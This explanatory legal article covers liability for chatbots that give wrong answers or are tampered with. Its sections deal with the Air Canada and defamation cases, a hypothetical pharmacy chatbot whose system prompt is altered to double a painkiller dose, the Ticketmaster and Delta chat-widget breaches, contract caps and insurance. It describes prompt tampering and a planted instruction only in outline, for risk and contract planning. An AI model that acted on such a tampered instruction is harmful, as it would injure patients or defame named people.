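Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

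The tribunal rejected what it took to be Air Canada's argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It also saw no reason Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but companies can expect them to reason similarly.

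No one has reported any tampering with Air Canada's chatbot. If an intruder had written the false refund rule, the airline could have argued that it had taken reasonable care and that a criminal had got past its precautions. But it would have needed evidence of those precautions, and paying the refund would have been cheaper than defending such a small claim.

Defamation is different because the person harmed is often not the one using the chatbot. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after a journalist read in a ChatGPT answer that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist hadn't believed the answer, ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any damage.

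Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August, so no court ruled on the claim. In October he brought a similar suit against Google.

A German court was stricter with xAI. In September 2025 it issued a preliminary injunction forbidding the company to let Grok repeat a false statement about how the campaign group Campact is funded. Grok had posted the statement from its own X account, and the court treated xAI as responsible for it.

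In a US defamation case, tampering would mainly affect whether the operator was at fault. A private person normally has to show that the publisher was at least negligent, and a public figure has to show that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a hacker makes a chatbot call a politician a thief, the politician's claim would probably fail at first because the operator doesn't know about the statement. Once somebody complains, an operator that leaves the altered prompt running for another week would have difficulty claiming it didn't know.

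An employee who planted the lie knew it was false. The claimant would then argue that the company is responsible for what its employee did at work. Whether it is responsible again depends on how closely the edit was connected with the employee's job.

Section 230, the American statute that protects websites from liability for what other people post, may also apply. Courts have not settled whether it protects answers a chatbot writes itself. An operator could argue that a sentence a hacker inserted came from somebody else, like a user's post. The argument is weaker if the hacker planted only an instruction and the model wrote the defamatory sentence. No court appears to have ruled on a defamatory answer that resulted from tampering.

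### A wrong dose under EU law

Suppose the pharmacy chain launches a new chatbot under its own name in Lithuania in January 2027. In March somebody changes the system prompt to double the maximum dose of a painkiller. A customer follows the advice for three days and spends a week in hospital with liver damage.

The customer's best claim is under the Lithuanian law that adopted the Product Liability Directive. They have to show what the chatbot told them, with a screenshot or the chain's logs, and that there was a defect. If an outside hacker got in through an endpoint that required no login, and the database let the chatbot's own account rewrite the prompt, the customer can point to both weaknesses as evidence of the defect. Doctors also have to connect the liver damage to the dose.

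The chain can't reduce its liability by blaming the hacker. Its better arguments are that the answer was information, not a product, that its security was as good as anyone could expect, or that the customer should have read the packet.

If an employee changed the prompt, the customer has an easier case. The edit probably went through the chain's own release system, so the chain would find it hard to deny that the change was within its control. The chain is liable as the manufacturer, not as an employer, so the customer doesn't have to show that the employee was acting for the company, and a grudge like Skelton's would make no difference to this claim.

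This customer probably can't claim under the GDPR, whoever made the edit, because the false dose involved nobody's personal data. If the tamperer had instead deleted a kidney condition from the customer's record, and the chatbot had used that record to recommend a dose, the customer could claim the cost of the injury under Article 82. The chain would then have to prove that its security was appropriate.

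### A wrong dose under US law

Suppose the same thing happens in California. The customer has $100,000 in medical bills and lost pay, and a jury values the pain and suffering at $200,000.

After an outside hack, the customer sues for negligence and has to prove that the chain was careless about security. A jury that finds the chain careless can still divide the blame. In a 1991 California case, a jury held a gunman 75% responsible for a shooting outside a bar, the bar 20% and the victim 5%. In California, any defendant found liable can be made to pay the whole financial loss, but pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If the jury puts 40% of the blame on the chain and 60% on the hacker, the chain can owe all of a $100,000 financial loss plus 40% of $200,000 for pain and suffering, or $180,000 in total.

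If an employee made the edit, the customer will also argue that the chain is vicariously liable. American courts often find that an employer isn't liable for an act that served only the employee's own purposes. California's courts are more willing than many to hold employers liable for employees' malicious acts, if the misconduct arose from the job.

A Walgreens pharmacist in Indiana broke company rules by looking up the prescription records of a customer who had previously had a relationship with the pharmacist's husband, and passed on what she found. Although her reasons were purely personal, an appeals court in 2014 upheld a verdict that made Walgreens liable for $1.44 million, because looking up records was the kind of thing she did at work. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot's operator when an editor changes a dose in the prompt, since editing prompts is an ordinary part of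 that job.

| Who changed the dose, and what the jury finds | Medical bills and lost pay | Pain and suffering | Total the chain owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker; the chain was 40% to blame | $100,000 | $80,000 | $180,000 |
| A hacker; the chain took reasonable care | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| An employee, within the scope of the job | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| An employee, outside the scope of the job; the chain was 40% to blame | $100,000 | $80,000 | $180,000 |
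| An employee, outside the scope of the job; the chain took reasonable care | $0 | $0 | $0 |

These figures apply to a customer who was not to blame and wins only on negligence or vicarious liability. If a court also accepted that the chatbot was a defective product, the chain could owe money even if it had taken reasonable care.

A chain that can't tell whether the tamperer was a hacker or an employee doesn't know which defence it has in either country. If it restored an old backup over its logs, it may also have destroyed its best evidence of reasonable care. An American judge who finds that a company destroyed electronic records to keep them from the other side can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company. A rushed restoration probably wouldn't meet that test, but the chain would still have to explain to the jury why it no longer has the altered prompt.

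## Dividing the loss between supplier and deployer

A pharmacy chain that compensates its customers will want the money back from its supplier if the tampering happened on the supplier's servers. How much it recovers depends mostly on their contract. Ticketmaster and Delta Air Lines both had this dispute after attackers altered chat widgets that other companies ran for them.

### How a chatbot read card details at Ticketmaster

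Ticketmaster rented a chatbot from Inbenta, a software company, to answer customers' questions on its ticket-selling websites. Customers' browsers fetched the chatbot's script directly from Inbenta's server. On 10 February 2018 an attacker added malicious code to the script.

A browser gives a script loaded this way the same access to the page as the website's own code. On a help page there would have been little to steal, but Ticketmaster had also put the chatbot on its payment page. When a customer submitted a form there, the added code copied what they had typed, which could include card numbers, security codes and passwords, and sent it to the attacker. The chatbot loaded automatically on some pages, so customers could have their card details stolen without using it.

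*Penalty Notice* (2020), from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, lists the warnings Ticketmaster received. In April the bank Monzo told Ticketmaster that a customer had mistyped a card's expiry date on its site and that a fraudster had then tried to use the card with the same wrong date. In May a Twitter user pointed out an extra line in Inbenta's script, and Ticketmaster replied that this was just the help widget. Outside investigators scanned 117 terabytes of data and found no malware. Ticketmaster had at first asked them to look only at Windows systems, but the altered script was on Inbenta's server.

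Ticketmaster found the code on 23 June, when it made a card payment on its own page and traced where the data went. If it had run that test on 16 April, around the time Monzo reported the mistyped date, it could have ended the 133-day breach 68 days earlier. Ticketmaster warned 9.4 million people in Europe that they might be affected, and Barclays reported about 60,000 compromised cards.

### The defences that the regulator rejected

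Ticketmaster blamed Inbenta, which had promised in the contract to keep its software free from malware. Ticketmaster said Inbenta had known of a possible problem since 20 February and had later given false assurances. Inbenta's chief executive said the company had not built the script for a payment page and would have advised against using it there. Ticketmaster then produced emails suggesting that Inbenta had known about the payment page.

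The ICO fined Ticketmaster £1.25 million in November 2020 without needing to settle that argument, because Ticketmaster had to protect its own payment page whatever Inbenta knew. The ICO held that the GDPR's integrity requirement obliged Ticketmaster to ensure that only authorised changes reached pages handling personal data. But Inbenta could change the script at any time without Ticketmaster's approval or knowledge.

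| Ticketmaster's defence | The ICO's answer |
|---|---|
| Inbenta had promised software free from malware | A contract doesn't protect a page as well as technical measures do |
| Nobody could have foreseen such a new kind of attack | Published warnings about third-party scripts went back to 2014 |
| Inbenta held a recognised security certificate, ISO 27001 | The standard doesn't apply directly to software development, and Ticketmaster had completed no vetting of Inbenta between 2013 and the breach |
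| Subresource integrity, the browser's check of a script's hash, was unworkable because the script kept changing | Ticketmaster didn't know how often it changed, and couldn't show that it had formally considered the check |
| The chatbot was not meant to handle card data, so the card industry's security rules did not cover it | The rules covered any component connected to the payment page |
| Inbenta had given false assurances | Banks and a Twitter user had already warned Ticketmaster |

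Ticketmaster accused the ICO of hindsight. Some of the published warnings were blog posts and one was an answer on a programmers' forum, so a large company could easily have missed them. The ICO had a stronger argument that Ticketmaster could have left the chatbot off the payment page, since it wasn't needed to take payments. The ICO didn't expect Ticketmaster to inspect Inbenta's private source code, so a deployer can meet its duty without doing its supplier's security checks.

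The ICO had first proposed a fine of £1.5 million, but reduced it by £250,000 because of the pandemic. The fine covered only the last four weeks of the breach, after the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. Ticketmaster's 2018 accounts included nearly £4 million in legal costs from the incident, more than three times the fine.

### How the Ticketmaster cases ended

Ticketmaster appealed against the fine in December 2020. By then 795 customers were suing it in the High Court, and Ticketmaster had brought its own claim there to make Inbenta pay some or all of the loss. Inbenta counterclaimed, alleging that Ticketmaster had broken their contract.

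In the First-tier Tribunal's *Ticketmaster UK Ltd v The Information Commissioner* (2021), Judge O'Connor paused the appeal until the High Court had ruled. He expected the High Court's judgment to help, partly because Inbenta would give evidence there. The ICO objected that the parties might settle and the tribunal would then have waited without getting a judgment, but the judge considered this speculative.

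In February 2022 Ticketmaster settled confidentially with more than 1,000 customers without admitting liability, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Ticketmaster settles class action for 2018 data breach* (2022). Clark's *Ticketmaster settles with contractor Inbenta in UK data-breach case* (2022) reports that it had also settled with Inbenta by 6 April. Ticketmaster dropped its GDPR appeal about three months after the customer settlement, according to Decision Marketing's *Ticketmaster drops GDPR appeal and pays £1.25m fine*.

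No court therefore decided how the two companies should share the loss, and the public doesn't know whether Inbenta paid anything. The courts also never ruled on Ticketmaster's argument that it wasn't responsible for data that went from a customer's browser to a thief without passing through its systems.

### Delta's claim against its chat supplier

The software company [24]7.ai ran a chat service on Delta's website. Between 26 September and 12 October 2017, an intruder used it to collect customers' names, addresses and card details. Bloomberg Law's *Delta Air Lines Sues Tech Company Over 2017 Customer Data Breach* (2019) reports that up to 825,000 customers may have been affected.

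Delta sued [24]7.ai in New York in August 2019 for fraud, negligence and breach of contract. It alleged that the intruder had logged in to [24]7.ai's network and changed the chat service's source code. According to Delta's complaint, as quoted by the National Law Review, many employees shared the same login, people with no clear need for the source code could access it, passwords were weak, and logging in required no second factor, such as a code from a phone.

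Delta also complained that [24]7.ai had known about the breach by October 2017 but told Delta only five months later, in LinkedIn messages to some Delta employees. Delta alleged that in February 2018, before disclosing the breach, [24]7.ai signed an agreement with it promising good security and prompt notice of any breach. [24]7.ai declined to comment when Delta sued.

If Delta could have proved that [24]7.ai was hiding a breach when it signed the contract, Delta would have had a strong case for fraud. Courts generally don't let a company use a liability cap to limit what it owes for its own fraud, so Delta might have recovered more than the contract allowed.

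A Philippine subsidiary of [24]7.ai had signed the security agreements. *Delta sues subcontractor over 2017 data breach* (Winant, 2019) cites a report that Delta accused [24]7.ai of using the subsidiary purely to limit its liability. Delta asked the court to hold the American parent company liable too. A deployer can avoid this problem by having the parent company guarantee the subsidiary's promises before the deployer signs.

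Delta sued to recover millions of dollars it had spent investigating the breach, notifying customers and paying for credit monitoring. There seems to be no public report of how the suit ended.

One customer sued both companies, but the court held that Delta's privacy policy was not a contract, according to Manatt's *Court Holds Delta’s Privacy Policy Isn’t a Contract*. The judge allowed her to rewrite her complaint, but she chose not to, and he dismissed the case in June 2019.

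In January 2022, a judge approved the settlement of a separate class action against [24]7.ai alone, brought on behalf of customers of Delta and several retailers. Willkie's *California federal judge grants final approval of class action data breach settlement* (2022) reports that customers could claim up to $2,000 each for certain documented expenses. The class had nearly 400,000 members (Bloomberg Law, 2022), but probably few had much to claim, because banks usually refund card fraud.

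In Britain the customers sued the deployer, which then claimed against its supplier, but in this American settlement the supplier dealt with the customers directly. A supplier therefore can't assume that its contract with the deployer limits what it may have to pay.

### Contract terms that decide who pays

The National Law Review calls Delta's suit unusual, because companies normally settle such losses through contracts and insurance. The pharmacy chain should therefore agree on these terms before it installs a widget.

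| Term | What the pharmacy should ask for | The problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted placement | A list of the pages and apps where the widget may run, which the supplier has approved in writing | Ticketmaster and Inbenta disagreed about the payment page |
| Required security | Named measures, such as individual logins, a second factor and two-person approval of changes | Delta says it received a paper describing "extensive" security |
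| Audit | Evidence every year, and a right to test the widget after any warning | Ticketmaster went five years between checks |
| Prompt notice | A report to a named contact within 24 hours of suspected tampering, even if no data leaked | Delta says it waited five months |
| Indemnity | Repayment of listed costs, including investigation, notification and customers' claims | Delta says [24]7.ai refused to reimburse it |
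| Liability cap | A separate, higher limit for breaches of security | A year's fees may be a tiny part of the loss |
| Access to logs | Records of every change to the widget, kept for a year, with copies on request within 48 hours | Ticketmaster couldn't see Inbenta's changes |

An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's specified losses. Stephenson Harwood's *An analysis of the Monetary Penalty Notice* (2020) advises companies to get wide indemnities from their digital suppliers. If the supplier has to pay only when it was at fault, the chain must first prove fault, which may be impossible without the supplier's logs. The chain is better off if the supplier must pay whenever somebody alters the widget on the supplier's systems.

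Some rights to recover losses exist even without an indemnity. The GDPR lets a company that has fully compensated its customers recover the supplier's share from the supplier. The EU's Product Liability Directive also lets a manufacturer claim from the maker of a defective component. But if a small software company supplies the component, the manufacturer can waive that right by contract, so the chain should check a start-up's standard contract for such a waiver before accepting it.

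The placement clause can hurt the deployer too. If the pharmacy chain agrees to keep the widget off its payment page and a web designer later adds it to every page, the supplier has good reason to refuse to pay. After each release, the chain's automated tests should therefore check which pages the widget appears on.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have offered

A large company can negotiate with a widget supplier, but a pharmacy chain that rents a model will probably have to accept the AI company's standard terms. OpenAI's 2023 business terms and Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms gave customers much less than the table recommends. Both companies revise their terms, so the chain should check the version it is about to accept.

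Both companies limited their liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. They also offered an indemnity against claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property, which would not help a pharmacy whose model had been poisoned.

OpenAI's terms promised specific security measures, including multi-factor authentication for its employees and a process for logging and responding to incidents. Their stated aim was to protect the service and customers' content against loss, access and disclosure. That aim did not mention alteration, but a customer could argue that an intruder who altered a model must first have gained access to it.

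OpenAI also made an exception for breaches of its security obligations, but only to the rule that neither side could claim indirect losses, such as some lost profits. The customer could claim those losses after such a breach, but the cap of 12 months' payments still applied.

Neither company's terms covered where a customer placed a widget, but their usage policies had a similar effect. In 2025 both required a qualified professional to be involved when a customer used their models for certain kinds of medical advice. If the pharmacy's chatbot told individual patients what dose to take without a pharmacist's involvement, the AI company could respond much as Inbenta did, by saying it had never agreed to this use.

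The GDPR fills some of the gaps. A supplier that processes personal data must report personal data breaches to the chain, provide evidence of its compliance, and allow audits. Large suppliers prefer to hand over an outside auditor's report. The chain should check whether the auditor examined who can change the model and the system prompt, or only how the supplier keeps data secret.

### A £10 million loss under different caps

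Suppose an intruder alters the pharmacy chain's widget on the supplier's server and steals customers' card details. The chain loses £10 million: £3 million spent on investigating the breach and notifying customers, £4 million paid in compensation, and £3 million in lost sales. The chain pays the supplier £200,000 a year. The supplier clearly broke its security promises and can pay whatever it owes.

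| What the contract allows | The supplier pays | The chain bears |
|---|---|---|
| A cap of one year's fees, with no exception | £200,000 | £9.8 million |
| A cap of ten years' fees for security breaches | £2 million | £8 million |
| A cap of £5 million for security breaches | £5 million | £5 million |
| No cap for security breaches, but no claim for lost sales | £7 million | £3 million |
| No cap for security breaches, and lost sales included | £10 million | Nothing |

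Under the ordinary cap, the supplier pays 2% of a loss it caused. The chain's lawyers should concentrate on the exception for security breaches, because raising the ordinary cap from one year's fees to two would recover only another £200,000.

How the contract calculates a year's fees also matters. If the cap is the amount the chain has paid in the previous 12 months, an attack two months into the contract leaves it with a cap of about £33,000. The chain can fix this by setting a minimum cap in pounds. A minimum also helps if the supplier lowers its price. If the price halved, a cap based on fees would halve too, but a theft of card details would cost as much as before.

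Suppliers have a reason to resist a higher cap. If the chance of such a breach is 1% a year, raising the cap from £200,000 to £5 million adds £48,000 a year to the supplier's expected costs, nearly a quarter of the fees. A breach at a widget supplier can also hit all its customers at once. With 50 customers like this one, the supplier would owe £250 million, which would probably bankrupt it. An unlimited indemnity from a small company may therefore be worth less than a £5 million cap backed by insurance.

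Delta is in a dispute over a liability cap with the security company CrowdStrike, whose update crashed computers around the world in July 2024. The update was faulty but had not been tampered with. Delta claimed $500 million, and CrowdStrike relied on the contract's liability limit and its exclusion of indirect losses, according to ASIS International.

Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that in May 2025 a Georgia judge dismissed Delta's claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission. CrowdStrike's lawyer was confident that the contract would cap any surviving claims in the single-digit millions of dollars. Even $9 million would be less than 2% of the $500 million Delta wanted. But the judge let a claim of gross negligence continue, and courts in many American states won't enforce a cap against a company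 that was grossly negligent.

English courts can also refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit on liability in a supplier's standard terms. They are less likely to help a large company that could have negotiated or bought insurance, and many international contracts fall outside the rule. So the pharmacy should assume that the cap it agrees to will apply.

### What cyber insurance may cover

A typical cyber insurance policy pays for investigators, lawyers, data recovery and letters to customers after an attack. It usually covers compensation for leaked data and may cover sales lost while systems are down. Some policies cover these losses only if the attack hit the policyholder's own systems. The pharmacy chain needs a policy that also covers attacks on its suppliers, since the thief never entered the chain's network.

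Suppose the chain has £5 million of insurance cover, pays the first £250,000 itself, and suffers only losses that the policy covers. With the supplier's ordinary cap of £200,000, the insurer pays £5 million and the chain bears £4.8 million. If the chain has negotiated the £5 million cap, the supplier pays £5 million, the insurer pays £4.75 million, and the chain bears £250,000.

An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the chain's right to recover the money from the supplier. The chain should tell its insurer about a low cap or a waiver before buying the policy, because either would reduce what the insurer could recover. It should also require the supplier to carry enough insurance to cover its liability up to the cap.

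Insurance might have covered many of Ticketmaster's legal costs, but probably not its fine, because English courts are reluctant to let companies insure against penalties for their own wrongdoing. Policies also commonly exclude dishonesty by senior executives, though many cover dishonesty by lower-ranking employees. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its cyber insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks.

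The chain must describe its security accurately when it applies for cyber insurance. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the manufacturer had wrongly claimed to use multi-factor authentication throughout its systems. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. A pharmacy that says on its application that it requires two-person approval, but lets administrators skip it, could lose its cover in the same way.

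Physical injury is a more serious gap for a pharmacy. Cyber policies usually exclude it because businesses normally insure against it through general liability policies. But insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims from those policies too. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI.

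If the £10 million were compensation for customers who had taken a wrong dose, the chain's cyber policy might therefore exclude the claim because it involves injuries, and its general liability policy might exclude it because it involves AI. If both did, and the supplier's liability were capped at £200,000, the chain would again bear £9.8 million. The exclusions are optional and their wording varies, so the chain should ask each insurer in writing whether it would pay if a tampered chatbot injured someone.

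Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by Lloyd's insurers, for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly, including chatbots that make mistakes. The pharmacy would need to check that the policy covers mistakes caused by an intruder, and injuries as well as financial losses.
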